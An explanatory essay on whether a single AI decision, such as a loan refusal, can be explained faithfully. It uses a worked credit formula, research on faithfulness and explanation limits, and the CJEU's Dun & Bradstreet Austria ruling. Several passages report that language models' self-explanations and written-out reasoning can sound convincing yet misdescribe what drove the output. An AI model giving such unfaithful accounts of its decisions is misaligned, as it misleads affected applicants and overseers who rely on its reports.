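# Can a single AI decision be explained faithfully when its training data cannot be fully summarised?

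## How a trained model reaches a decision and what there is to explain

When a bank's artificial intelligence (AI) system refuses a loan, the applicant may ask why. People may ask the same of employers and public agencies that use AI to decide, or help decide, who gets an interview or a benefit. Many of these systems rest on machine learning, in which developers run a procedure that derives the decision rule from records of past cases, the training data. Some laws now require an account of both the decision and the data. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies that offer "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan assessment. It requires them to plan how they will explain, as far as is technically feasible, the result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data (translated by Sun Gyoo Kang in *South Korea's AI Framework Act and Its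 Obligations for Businesses*, 2025). Can the bank still tell the applicant truthfully why the system refused the loan if it learned from more material than anyone could describe in a few pages?

### From past loans to one score

Take a lender that scores every applicant with this formula and accepts anyone who reaches 10:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 20 × missed payments + 10

An applicant with an income of 30,000 and one missed payment gets 15 − 20 + 10 = 5. The lender refuses.

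The numbers 0.5, −20 and 10 in the formula are the model's parameters. A credit manager could have picked them by hand, but in a trained model a computer finds them using records of old loans, which show each borrower's income, missed payments and whether they repaid or defaulted. Training typically starts with arbitrary parameters. The computer scores all the old borrowers, compares the scores with whether they repaid, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps until further adjustments stop helping. If borrowers with missed payments often defaulted in the records, the parameter for missed payments ends up strongly negative. If the link had been weaker, that parameter might have been −5, and with the rest of the formula unchanged, the same applicant would have scored 20 and got the loan.

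Once training is over, the lender no longer needs the old records to score a new applicant. The calculation uses only the model's parameters and two facts about the applicant. A few methods still need the past records when they make a decision. One is k-nearest neighbours, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) includes in a large comparison of readable models. It stores the past cases and decides by finding those most similar to the new one, so the records are part of the model.

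Part of this decision came from people at the lender rather than from the data. They chose the two inputs, chose to predict repayment, and set the threshold at 10. With a threshold of 5, the model would have approved this applicant without any change to its parameters.

### What changes in a larger model

Real credit models usually have more than two inputs, and banks disagree about how many to use. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) lists the choice of algorithm and input data among the early decisions that affect both a model's accuracy and its transparency. Boosted trees are one popular, more complex alternative to a formula. A single decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests (any missed payments? income below 35,000?) that anyone can follow. Boosting adds up the outputs of many such trees, each trained to correct the errors of those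 before it. *HyConEx* (2025), a paper on a classifier that explains its own predictions, notes that these ensembles predict very well on tables of data, but that combining so many trees often obscures how any one decision came about.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, describes deep neural networks as layers of connected nodes in which every connection has a strength, or "weight". These weights are most of the network's parameters, and training adjusts them when the network makes mistakes. In a network that processes images, early layers may come to respond to edges and later ones to faces, although no engineer specified either. The parameter 0.5 in the loan formula means half a point for each thousand of income, but a parameter deep inside a network links two intermediate quantities that have no names. The arithmetic is still only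 multiplication, addition and a few simple functions. Anyone with the parameters could in principle print out every step, but the printout would be enormous and most of its lines would mean nothing to the applicant.

A large language model, a network trained to produce text, also has a different kind of training data. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a first stage, pre-training, in which developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In later stages, they train it further on selected examples and reward outputs they want. Some of this later data is synthetic, and developers also train some models on the outputs of a stronger model. A lender that uses a language model to assess applications may therefore rely on training data that contain few past loans, or none from that lender. The lender supplies its written instructions and the application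 as input.

A language model can also give the same application different answers on different runs, because its parameters fix a probability for each possible next piece of text and software commonly draws from those probabilities at random. The same report distinguishes the model from the system built around it, which may add filters, other software or access to a database. A refusal could come from the model or from any of these additions. Many recent systems also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which look like an explanation but may not be one.

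### Four questions in one "why"

A refused applicant who asks "why?" may be asking any of four questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

*Why this output?* The applicant scored 5, below the bar of 10, because income added 15, the missed payment took away 20 and the constant added 10. This question is about one calculation, and the answer is immediately useful because an applicant who has never missed a payment will see that somebody entered the wrong number.

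*Why does the model weigh the features this way?* Here the applicant accepts the sum and asks where the −20 came from. The answer is historical and involves the old loans, the training procedure and the choices people made before training began, such as leaving out the reason for a missed payment.

*Is the weighing warranted?* In the formula, one missed payment cancels out 40,000 of income. Whether it should depends partly on facts about borrowers and partly on what a lender may fairly hold against someone. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates explanations of how a model works from explanations of how the world works. A refusal letter can easily mix the two. "You missed a payment, and people who miss payments default" contains one claim of each kind. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) adds that a pattern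 in a fitted model may not hold in the population, and a pattern in the population may not reveal a cause. Missed payments might be associated with later default only because losing a job leads to both. Inspecting the formula cannot supply the evidence needed for a causal account, and even that evidence would not be enough to show that the lender acted acceptably. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, complains that the usual explanation tools identify the features that influenced an output but do not establish whether the reasoning is defensible by any explicit standard.

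An account of one applicant's score cannot show whether other applicants were treated alike. The formula gives equal scores to any two applicants with equal inputs, but this is a modest kind of equal treatment and depends on the inputs being right. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. If the people filling in its questionnaire get one entry in a hundred wrong, more than half of all questionnaires will contain at least one error. Two people with identical histories can then get different scores even when the model works as designed.

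### One decision or the whole model

A decision-level explanation describes why a system gave a particular output for a particular input, while a model-level explanation describes how the system behaves in general. Technical papers call these "local" and "global" explanations. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) divides both kinds into abductive explanations, which identify features that were enough to produce the outcome, and contrastive explanations, which identify what would have to change for the outcome to differ.

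The loan formula is small enough to try this by hand. The missed payment alone was not enough to produce the refusal, because someone with one missed payment and an income of 40,000 scores 10 and gets the loan. The income of 30,000 alone was not enough either, because someone with that income and no missed payments scores 25 and also gets the loan. Only the two together guarantee a refusal. In contrastive terms, the applicant would have needed either no missed payments or an income of 40,000 to get the loan.

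A second applicant has never missed a payment. That alone guarantees acceptance, since the score cannot fall below 10 whatever the income. It is correct to describe the model as giving half a point per thousand of income, but income made no difference to this applicant's decision. A true description of the model can therefore mislead about a single case, and it would be just as wrong to infer from this case that the lender ignores income. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) has a similar example, in which one applicant's income almost entirely determines the outcome regardless of age, but income may still be a poor guide to the model as a whole if its outcomes depend on how features combine.

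Explaining a single decision is not always computationally easier than explaining the whole model. The same paper reports an earlier result on finding the smallest set of features that explains an outcome to within a chosen margin of error. Under certain assumptions about how the inputs are distributed, a simple step-by-step procedure gets within a fixed factor of the smallest model-level explanation, but no such approximation exists for the decision-level version of the problem. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* finds that most of the explanation problems it studies are NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly, though some become manageable when the explanation is short or the model is suitably restricted. These are worst-case results about finding the best explanation, so they do not excuse a lender whose model has only two inputs from explaining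 its decisions.

### Models simple enough to read

The loan formula needs no separate explanation because people can read it directly. Billa and colleagues count linear formulas, small decision trees and short symbolic expressions among the models that can be read this way. They contrast these with post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure produces an account of a complex model after training. They warn that this account, being an approximation, may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

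A formula becomes harder to read as it gets longer. Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models wherever possible, cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. A formula with two hundred terms has the same form as the lender's, but almost nobody could take it in.

For data in tables, readable models lose less accuracy than the standard objection to them suggests. Accuracy matters because a lender whose model predicts less well refuses more people who would have repaid and lends to more who will not. Rudin points to a model of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and that being able to interpret the results and reprocess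 the data brought significant improvements. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven commonly used models on twenty tabular datasets. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and sums the results; the loan formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Across 68,500 model runs, there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

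Even if there is "no strict trade-off", a readable model may be less accurate than an opaque one on a particular dataset, and results from twenty benchmarks may not hold for a bank's loans. Billa and colleagues tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, but compared them only with one another, not with opaque models. In tasks that sort cases into two classes, such as accepting or refusing a loan, no readable method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics gave little help in predicting which method would perform best. A lender therefore has to try several. Models built to be especially sparse also took markedly longer to train.

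Leonelli objects that Rudin wrote when people could still choose between a readable model and an opaque one, and that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. This seems right for reading a letter about why someone stopped working, but irrelevant to weighing two numbers. Leonelli's own proposal in effect separates these tasks. In a benefits case, a language model would extract facts such as employment status, income and residency from the documents, and an explicit probability model, specified in advance by experts, would draw the conclusion. People could then inspect how the facts were weighed but not how they were extracted, and Leonelli identifies the translation from language into the probability model's variables as the least certain part of the design.

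### Who is asking

The person who wants the explanation is often not the person using the system. A loan officer enters the application and reads the score, while the applicant, the affected person, may never see the system. The officer mostly needs to know how the model behaves in general and when to distrust it, but the applicant needs an account of one refusal. The Korean Act defines the two roles separately, and this distinction could affect whether applicants must be notified. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, written for the news site ZDNet Korea, 김 (2026) reported a warning from the lawyer Kang Ji-won that a lender using its own AI could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so does not have to tell applicants that AI assessed them.

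Suppose the applicant asks the lender to explain the decision. According to one argument, if the lender's model is large, neither the lender nor anyone else can explain a single decision faithfully, meaning in a way that is true to what the model did. The reasoning is that a model's output depends on its parameters, the parameters depend on the training data, and no short description of a large training set captures everything the data contributed to those parameters.

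## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Whether that argument works depends on what "true to what the model did" requires. Suppose the lender writes to the refused applicant, "You asked to borrow more than your income supports." The applicant may well believe this, since lenders often refuse people for that reason. But the formula has no input for the size of the loan, so this explanation of the refusal is false.

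Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's output. They take both ideas from earlier work, but complain that researchers often conflate them. One of their examples is a program that learns to write explanations by imitating ones written by people. Its explanations will convince people, but they are not guaranteed to describe the model. They suggest that the worst case may be a judge trusting a convincing but false explanation of a risk score.

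For the same reason, they would not ask people to grade explanations for faithfulness. Anyone who could judge this by reading an explanation would already understand the model. They also deny that an explanation is faithful just because it helps people do their jobs. A system could highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the odd highlights would make them suspicious, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

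Faithfulness is also different from accuracy. If a clerk typed in a missed payment that never happened, "the missed payment took off 20 points" is a faithful explanation of a mistaken refusal. A faithful explanation doesn't have to be complete either. This one leaves out income, but it correctly describes how the recorded missed payment affected the score. It would be unfaithful if the lender added that nothing else mattered, because an applicant with one missed payment and an income of 40,000 gets the loan.

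"Completeness" also has a narrower technical meaning. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a test in which the contributions assigned to the features must add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its output for a comparison case. Our comparison case, someone with an income of 40,000 and no missed payments, scores 30, which is 25 more than our applicant. Income accounts for 5 of those points and the missed payment for 20. A false split of 15 and 10 would also pass the test, because it adds up to 25 as well.

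### Matching the outputs and matching the steps

The lender could make all the same decisions with a shorter rule that accepts anyone whose income is at least 40,000 times their number of missed payments. A computer using this rule would never calculate a score. As an explanation of the original system, the shorter rule would therefore give the correct decision every time but misdescribe the steps that led to it.

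Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. Researchers who accept this can run the explanation as a model and measure its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the original. The two versions of the lender's rule show that the assumption is false. This matters little to the applicant, because both versions give the same advice about what to change, but an engineer repairing the software would need to know the actual steps.

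To check the steps, researchers propose a simple algorithm, match its intermediate quantities to parts of the network, overwrite one of those parts and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In the loan formula, replacing the subtotal of −20 with 0 should move the score from 5 to 25. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that causal abstraction, the strict form of this idea, is all or nothing, which makes it awkward for explanations that are partly right. These interventions can show that an account of the steps is false, but more than one account may pass. In the experiments of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), several different algorithms matched the same network perfectly, and several different parts of the network each reproduced its behaviour without error.

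### Deleting features

Most tests for explanations of single decisions stay outside the model. The explanation names the features that mattered, and the tester removes them from the input and watches the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse eight measures of this general kind, including these three:

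- *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the model's support for its decision when the tester removes the named features. A larger fall is better.
- *Sufficiency* is the fall when the tester keeps only the named features. A smaller fall is better.
- *Infidelity* applies to explanations that give each feature a number. It is the squared gap between the change those numbers predict and the change that occurs, averaged over many alterations. If an explanation puts the cost of the missed payment at 15 points and removing it adds 20, the squared gap is 25.

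These measures can contradict one another. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, and an applicant has both. The explanation "because of the bankruptcy" scores perfectly on sufficiency, since the bankruptcy alone still leads to refusal. It gets the worst possible score on comprehensiveness, since the applicant would still be refused without the bankruptcy. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

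They argue that a tester has to decide what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on the claim and how to combine the results. "Because of the bankruptcy" could mean that the bankruptcy was enough for a refusal or that the applicant would have got the loan without it, and only one of these is true. Once the tester has made these decisions, whether the explanation is faithful has a definite answer. They do not conclude that some of the measures are broken. Their view seems right, and it puts much of the vagueness in the explanations rather than in the idea of faithfulness.

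The choice of comparisons matters even for the loan formula. Every application must include an income, so "removing" income means replacing it with another value. US law leaves lenders a similar choice. A creditor that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and under the official commentary those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues explain that the commentary gives two example methods. The creditor can identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants.

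Suppose we compare our applicant with people who only just passed, who average one missed payment and an income of 42,000. Our applicant scores 6 points lower on income and the same on missed payments, so the main reason is income. Now suppose we compare our applicant with all applicants, who average 0.2 missed payments and an income of 50,000. Our applicant scores 10 points lower on income and 16 points lower on missed payments, so the main reason is the missed payment. Both letters would be faithful to the formula, provided that each states its comparison, because otherwise the applicant cannot tell what "main reason" means.

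Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem in image recognition. They tested more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 images by deleting the pixels each method marked as most important. The methods' ranking changed with the replacement for the deleted pixels, such as black, an average colour or random noise. They also proved that even for a linear model, the same type as the loan formula, filling with zeros favours one group of methods and adding noise favours another. A related test, which starts from a blank image and restores the important pixels, gave steadier rankings. But most of the score came from images quite unlike real ones, where a model's behaviour may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary inputs.

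### Predicting the model

Someone who understands why a model made one decision should be better at predicting its next one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this idea to test explanations in two rounds. A predictor first sees a question, the model's answer and an altered question, and guesses how the model will answer the altered one. The predictor then guesses again after seeing the model's explanation, and the explanation's score is how much it improves the guesses. Since the test compares each guess with the model's actual answer, a persuasive but false explanation should lower the score.

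*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a test of this kind and found that language models' explanations of themselves do help. But the result can depend on who is guessing. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five other language models of varying ability. The explanations made confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the output, which hurt the strong predictors. The weak predictors still benefited, presumably because their unaided guesses were less accurate.

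A predictor can also do well without using the explanation at all, a problem raised by *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). That paper treats prediction as a measure of usefulness rather than of faithfulness to the model's internals, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) counts it as a special case of faithfulness. When a predictor does poorly, the explanation may be false, or it may be true and the predictor may have failed to see what follows from it.

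Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because explanations simplify and the information they lose will sometimes matter. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and urged researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, if necessary for one input at a time. Six years later, there is a mathematical version of this claim.

### A limit on complete explanations

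Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret its explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program could use it to calculate, to any desired precision, the probability of every output the model might give.

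A copy of the model's code and parameters is one faithful explanation, but nobody could read it. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits even at reduced precision. A person reading English day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the parameters would take about 14 years. The question is whether a much shorter explanation could be as faithful.

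Their answer is an inequality. In words, the model's expected log perplexity plus the length of the explanation is at least the expected conditional Kolmogorov complexity of the right outputs, up to small terms. In symbols:

E[−log₂ Q(Y | X)] + E[ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c

X is an input, Y is the right output for it, and E means the average over the cases the AI is given.

- *Log perplexity.* Q(Y | X) is the probability that the model gives to the right output. Perplexity is 1 divided by that probability, and its logarithm is a number of bits. A model that gives the right answer a probability of one half has a log perplexity of 1 bit, and one that gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. Lower is better.
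- *Explanation length.* ℓ is the most bits that an explanation with that many characters could need. Plain English text takes 7 bits per character.
- *Conditional Kolmogorov complexity.* C(Y | X) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces Y when given X. A million repetitions of "01" have a very short program. A million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list of results.
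- *The constant.* c depends on the programming language and on the program that interprets the explanation, but not on the model or the input.

The proof uses the explanation to build a program that produces Y from X. A computer can calculate the model's probabilities from a completely faithful explanation. Given those probabilities, a code of about −log₂ Q(Y | X) bits is enough to identify the right answer, because efficient codes give short labels to likely answers. The explanation and the code together form the program, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest program that produces Y from X. The extra logarithm counts the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

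To apply the inequality to lending, we can treat a list of a million applications as one input and the million correct answers, repaid or defaulted, as one output. Suppose the shortest program that produces the answers from the applications is 600,000 bits long, and a good model has a log perplexity of 0.2 bits per applicant, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 87%. Its log perplexity over the whole list is then 200,000 bits. If we ignore the constant and the logarithmic term, which is only about 37 bits, the explanation must contain at least 400,000 bits. At 7 bits per character, that is about 57,000 characters, or roughly 10,000 words. A worse model could have a shorter explanation. If its log perplexity over the list were 590,000 bits, the minimum would fall to a few hundred words.

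### How much the inequality proves

Some of those 600,000 bits may come from chance. Borrowers fall ill or lose their jobs after they apply, and no one could have predicted this from the application. No model can learn this part, so it appears on both sides of the inequality, making the answers more complex and raising the perplexity of even the best model. If all 600,000 bits were chance, no model could average less than 600,000 bits of log perplexity, and the inequality would set no minimum length for the explanation. The inequality requires a long explanation only to the extent that the complexity comes from patterns the model has learned.

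Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that randomness alone implies nothing about length. They show that complexity can exceed randomness by any amount, with the example of an environment whose one right answer is a long, fixed string with no pattern. The example shows that such environments are possible, but not that lending is one of them. Rudin's three-rule model, which predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS, suggests that in some decisions about people, the part anyone has managed to learn is small. Language is probably different. Suzuki and Wang point out that nobody produced good text by computer until very large models came along, and take this as a sign that no short program can do it. They also concede that there is little hope of computing the complexity of a real environment, so a particular lender cannot use the theorem to work out how long its explanation would have to be.

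The theorem uses shortness as a stand-in for interpretability. This is legitimate for an impossibility result, because if people can only understand short explanations, ruling out short explanations rules out understandable ones. A long but repetitive text is not a counterexample, since a short program could replace it. But the theorem does not specify a length at which understanding fails. Ten thousand words would be far too long for a refusal letter but ordinary for a regulator's file. People also use long documents without reading them through, such as when they look up one rule in a tax code.

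An explanation can leave out what its reader already knows, such as facts about lending or the English language. The proof accounts for this with the constant c, which subtracts three times the length of the program that interprets the explanation. A program that contains more of this knowledge is longer, so the guaranteed minimum is lower. The result is strongest when the environment is far more complex than anything the reader already knows.

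Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. For complex, high-performing systems, this follows if "incomplete" means that nobody could rebuild the model from the explanation. But at one point they also say that explanations will continue to be "unfaithful", which goes further than the theorem, because an explanation can be too short to reproduce the model and still contain no false statement.

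### Whole models and their neighbourhoods

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) compares an explanation directly with the model, treating the explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model. The complexity of each is the length of the shortest program that computes it for every input. Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem states that an explanation simpler than the model by more than a fixed constant must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the explanation's short program would also compute the model. A perfect explanation of a whole model therefore cannot be simpler than the model.

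"At least one input" may mean exactly one, and the theorem does not identify it. A large model might follow the loan formula for everyone with an income below 200,000 and do something very complicated above that. The formula would be wrong as a description of the model as a whole, but exactly right for our applicant and anyone in even a remotely similar position.

This also limits Rao's conclusion that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error. Rao measures error by the worst case over all inputs, so if an explanation of a yes-or-no decision system gets the decision wrong for one applicant in a billion, it has the largest possible error. But Rao allows regulators to set a requirement for only the inputs relevant to some purpose, which seems a more useful standard for a person who has been refused a loan.

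Rao's companion result is that a local explanation, which has to hold only for inputs near a given one, can be much simpler than a global one. Because it has fewer cases to get right, the best local explanation of a given complexity has an error no larger than that of the best global one. Rao also compares how quickly the complexity needed grows for models whose output never changes faster than some fixed rate. One way to describe such a model is to divide the input space into small cells and list a value for each. With ten divisions per feature, two features need 100 cells and twenty features need 10²⁰. Rao's figure for a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size relative to the permitted error.

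The proof supports that figure only for very small neighbourhoods, where a single value is close enough for everyone. For larger ones, Rao again divides the area into cells but does not count the length added by listing a value for each. In the loan example, the part of the proof that works yields the explanation that, among people with one missed payment, anyone whose income is within 2,000 of the applicant's scores within one point of 5. That is true and short, but it does not tell an applicant what would have changed the decision. The cell count is also an upper limit for the whole class of models, and many can be described far more briefly. The loan formula, for example, takes one line however finely the inputs are divided. Local explanations can therefore be much simpler, but they are not guaranteed to be, because a model can also behave in complicated ways close to a particular applicant.

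### One refusal

Suzuki and Wang's inequality also covers explanations of single inputs, but it barely constrains explanations of a loan decision. The output is "accept" or "refuse", and a program that prints one of those words is a few dozen bits long, so the inequality's constant makes the bound trivial. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the statement "the model refuses this application" is completely faithful by their definition because it reproduces the output perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the model refused. The applicant wants a true account of how the decision would have differed in other circumstances.

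Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a network that takes two hundred inputs, and the network refuses the same applicant. The lender runs the application again without the missed payment, and the network accepts it. The network also accepts it when the lender restores the missed payment and raises the income to 40,000. The lender can now write: "With everything else unchanged, we would have approved your application if you had not missed a payment, or if your income had been 40,000." Two runs of the model are enough to check both claims. If the system's answers vary at random, the lender needs to repeat each run and report how often the decision changed. The theorems do not rule out this letter, because nobody could use it to predict the decisions on all other applicants, and the lender does not claim that they could.

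The rule "We accept anyone whose income is at least 40,000 for each missed payment" was true of the formula. If the network is much more complex than this rule, the rule must be wrong about somebody, and a letter that stated it would not be faithful. Even "any income above 40,000 would have been enough" goes beyond what the lender checked, since a network could accept this applicant at 40,000 and refuse them at 45,000. The more cases a statement covers, the harder it is to verify. With just 50 yes-or-no inputs there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, too many to try one by one.

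The letter also leaves out what happened inside the network between the application and the refusal. Suzuki and Wang note that their theorem extends to internal states if one counts them as part of the output. The output is then a long list of intermediate numbers instead of one word, and a complete explanation of even a single decision may have to be very long.

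## Explaining the criteria and explaining the mechanism

The lender's letter told the applicant which changes would have led to approval, but did not describe the computation that led from the application to the refusal. Whether that omission matters depends on what explanation the lender owes the applicant. People can also mean several things by "the reason" for a refusal.

### What the lender says and what the model uses

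Suppose the lender's website says, "We look at your income, your savings and your record of repaying debts." These are its official criteria, the considerations an organisation says its decisions rest on. The loan formula, however, uses only income and missed payments. These are its operative criteria, the features of the input that the output actually depends on. An applicant who reads the website and spends a year building up savings will get the same score as before.

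The mechanism is the internal computation that turns the input into the output. The loan formula has a different mechanism from the shorter rule, which makes the same decisions without calculating a score, but both have the same operative criteria. The explanation "We refused you because of your missed payment together with your income" is true whichever program the lender runs.

A justification gives reasons why a decision is acceptable, not an account of how it was made. The lender might argue that borrowers who have missed a payment default more often and that it has to protect its depositors. This could be a good argument even if the model ignored missed payments. A lender could also describe its operative criteria with perfect accuracy and have no defence for them.

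The lender can discover operative criteria without understanding the mechanism, as it did when it reran the application through the network with two hundred inputs. Explaining the criteria therefore usually takes much less work than explaining the mechanism.

### A postcode that stands in for ethnicity

Suppose the lender adds postcodes to its formula, and training produces a 15-point deduction for anyone who lives in the north of the city. Postcode is now an operative criterion, but strictly speaking ethnicity is not, because the lender does not record it and so the model does not receive it as an input.

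A thousand people apply from each half of the city. In the north, 800 of them belong to an ethnic minority, and in the south, 100 do. The deduction for northern addresses therefore falls on 800 of the 900 minority applicants (89%) and only 200 of the other 1,100 (18%). The statement "We do not use ethnicity" is still true of the inputs, and a letter telling a northern applicant that a southern address would have led to approval may also be faithful. Neither would reveal the pattern, which appears only when someone compares the two groups.

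Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, warns that apparently neutral data can bring race or gender into credit scoring in this way. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive offers some protection by limiting credit assessments to relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A postcode does not clearly count as such information, although a lender might argue that it indicates housing costs.

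Discrimination is harder to detect when no single input causes it. A network could combine postcode, schooling and shopping habits into an intermediate quantity that closely tracks ethnicity. Changing only the postcode might then not reverse the refusal, so a tester who altered one feature at a time could miss the problem. Comparing refusal rates would show that the groups fared differently, and comparing applicants with similar finances would narrow down the cause. But an account of the criteria may not be enough to establish that the network had in effect reconstructed ethnicity, so an auditor might have to look inside it.

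### A network with no rule that anyone wrote

A credit manager could have written the loan formula, but nobody wrote the rule inside the network, so the lender has no document from which to copy the network's criteria into a letter. The network still has criteria. If it refuses an application but accepts the same application without the missed payment, the refusal depended on the missed payment, even though nobody intended this.

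The network may still lack a short list of criteria. An applicant might fall 5 points short because each of a hundred inputs lowered their score by a twentieth of a point compared with someone who just passes. A letter that gave the four "main reasons" would account for only 0.2 of the 5 points. A faithful letter would have to say that the refusal resulted from many small shortfalls and that correcting any one of them would not have changed it. That is disappointing to read, but it might stop the applicant from spending months on something that would make no difference.

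With a language model, it can also be unclear what counts as a feature. Suppose the lender instructs a language model to consider income, employment and repayment record, and an applicant's covering letter includes the sentence "I was let go in March." The model recommends refusal. If it still does so when the sentence reads "My job ended in March," the job loss may well have been the reason. If it now recommends approval, the wording made the difference, and wording is not one of the lender's criteria. The instructions contain the official criteria, but only tests like this one can show whether the model follows them.

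### People who are wrong about their own reasons

A lender could reply, with good evidence, that its loan officers would do no better. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. Their explanations were sincere but wrong about the criteria they had used.

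In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make a similar point about judges. A written opinion may not reveal what caused a decision, and the judge may not know either. Appeal courts generally do not try to find out. An appeal judge may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor favours the police, but will still review the reasons in the opinion.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people often hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. They consider it a double standard to demand an account of software's inner workings when we accept an official's reasons without asking how the official's brain works.

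This is a good argument against requiring a full account of the mechanism, but a much weaker one against requiring the operative criteria. A lender cannot reliably test a loan officer by showing them the same application twice with one entry changed, because the officer is likely to remember the first version. It can run this test on a model in seconds. A hundred loan officers also have different prejudices, some of which cancel out, whereas a single model applies the same prejudices to every applicant. It is reasonable to expect more of the model when the expectations are easy to meet and when failing to meet them affects more people.

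### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that CK was not creditworthy enough. The dispute over what the agency had to tell CK led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

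The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019, an Austrian court found this insufficient to explain the score. Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing more. Vienna's city authorities decided that the company had done enough and declined to enforce the judgment, so CK went to court again.

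Someone who knows only that a score weights its factors equally cannot work out why a particular person failed or what would have changed the result. Suppose the score is the average of three factors, the pass mark is 65, and a person gets 90, 80 and 10, for an average of 60. The low third value is the obvious problem, and raising it from 10 to 25 would have been enough to pass.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted CK to have the missing information: the personal data used, the formula, CK's value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation.

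The court had reason to want a check, because the information that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK, including a score, suggested very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had treated CK as unable to afford €10 a month. The refusal seems to have been based on different criteria from those the agency described.

The Court of Justice ruled that people in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" makes faithfulness part of the legal duty. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the "equal weighting" result, the agency had to explain how it had arrived at that profile.

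The judges also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. Disclosing the mechanism therefore does not meet a company's obligation, and the mechanism's complexity is no excuse for failing to meet it. One passage mentions a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism", but "mechanism" here presumably means the procedure in outline rather than the computation, since the same judgment rejects a step-by-step description.

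The judges suggested that CK could be told how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The lender's letter does this when it gives the income that would have secured approval. The judges left the Austrian court to decide whether such what-if information is enough in CK's case, and did not say that it always will be. What-if explanations also have limits.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes slightly further than the provisional English text of the judgment. According to the release, people must be able to understand which of their data the company used "and how", while the corresponding paragraph of the judgment mentions only which data. This probably makes little practical difference, because the judgment elsewhere requires an explanation of the principles the company applied to the data, and a bare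 list of inputs would not provide one.

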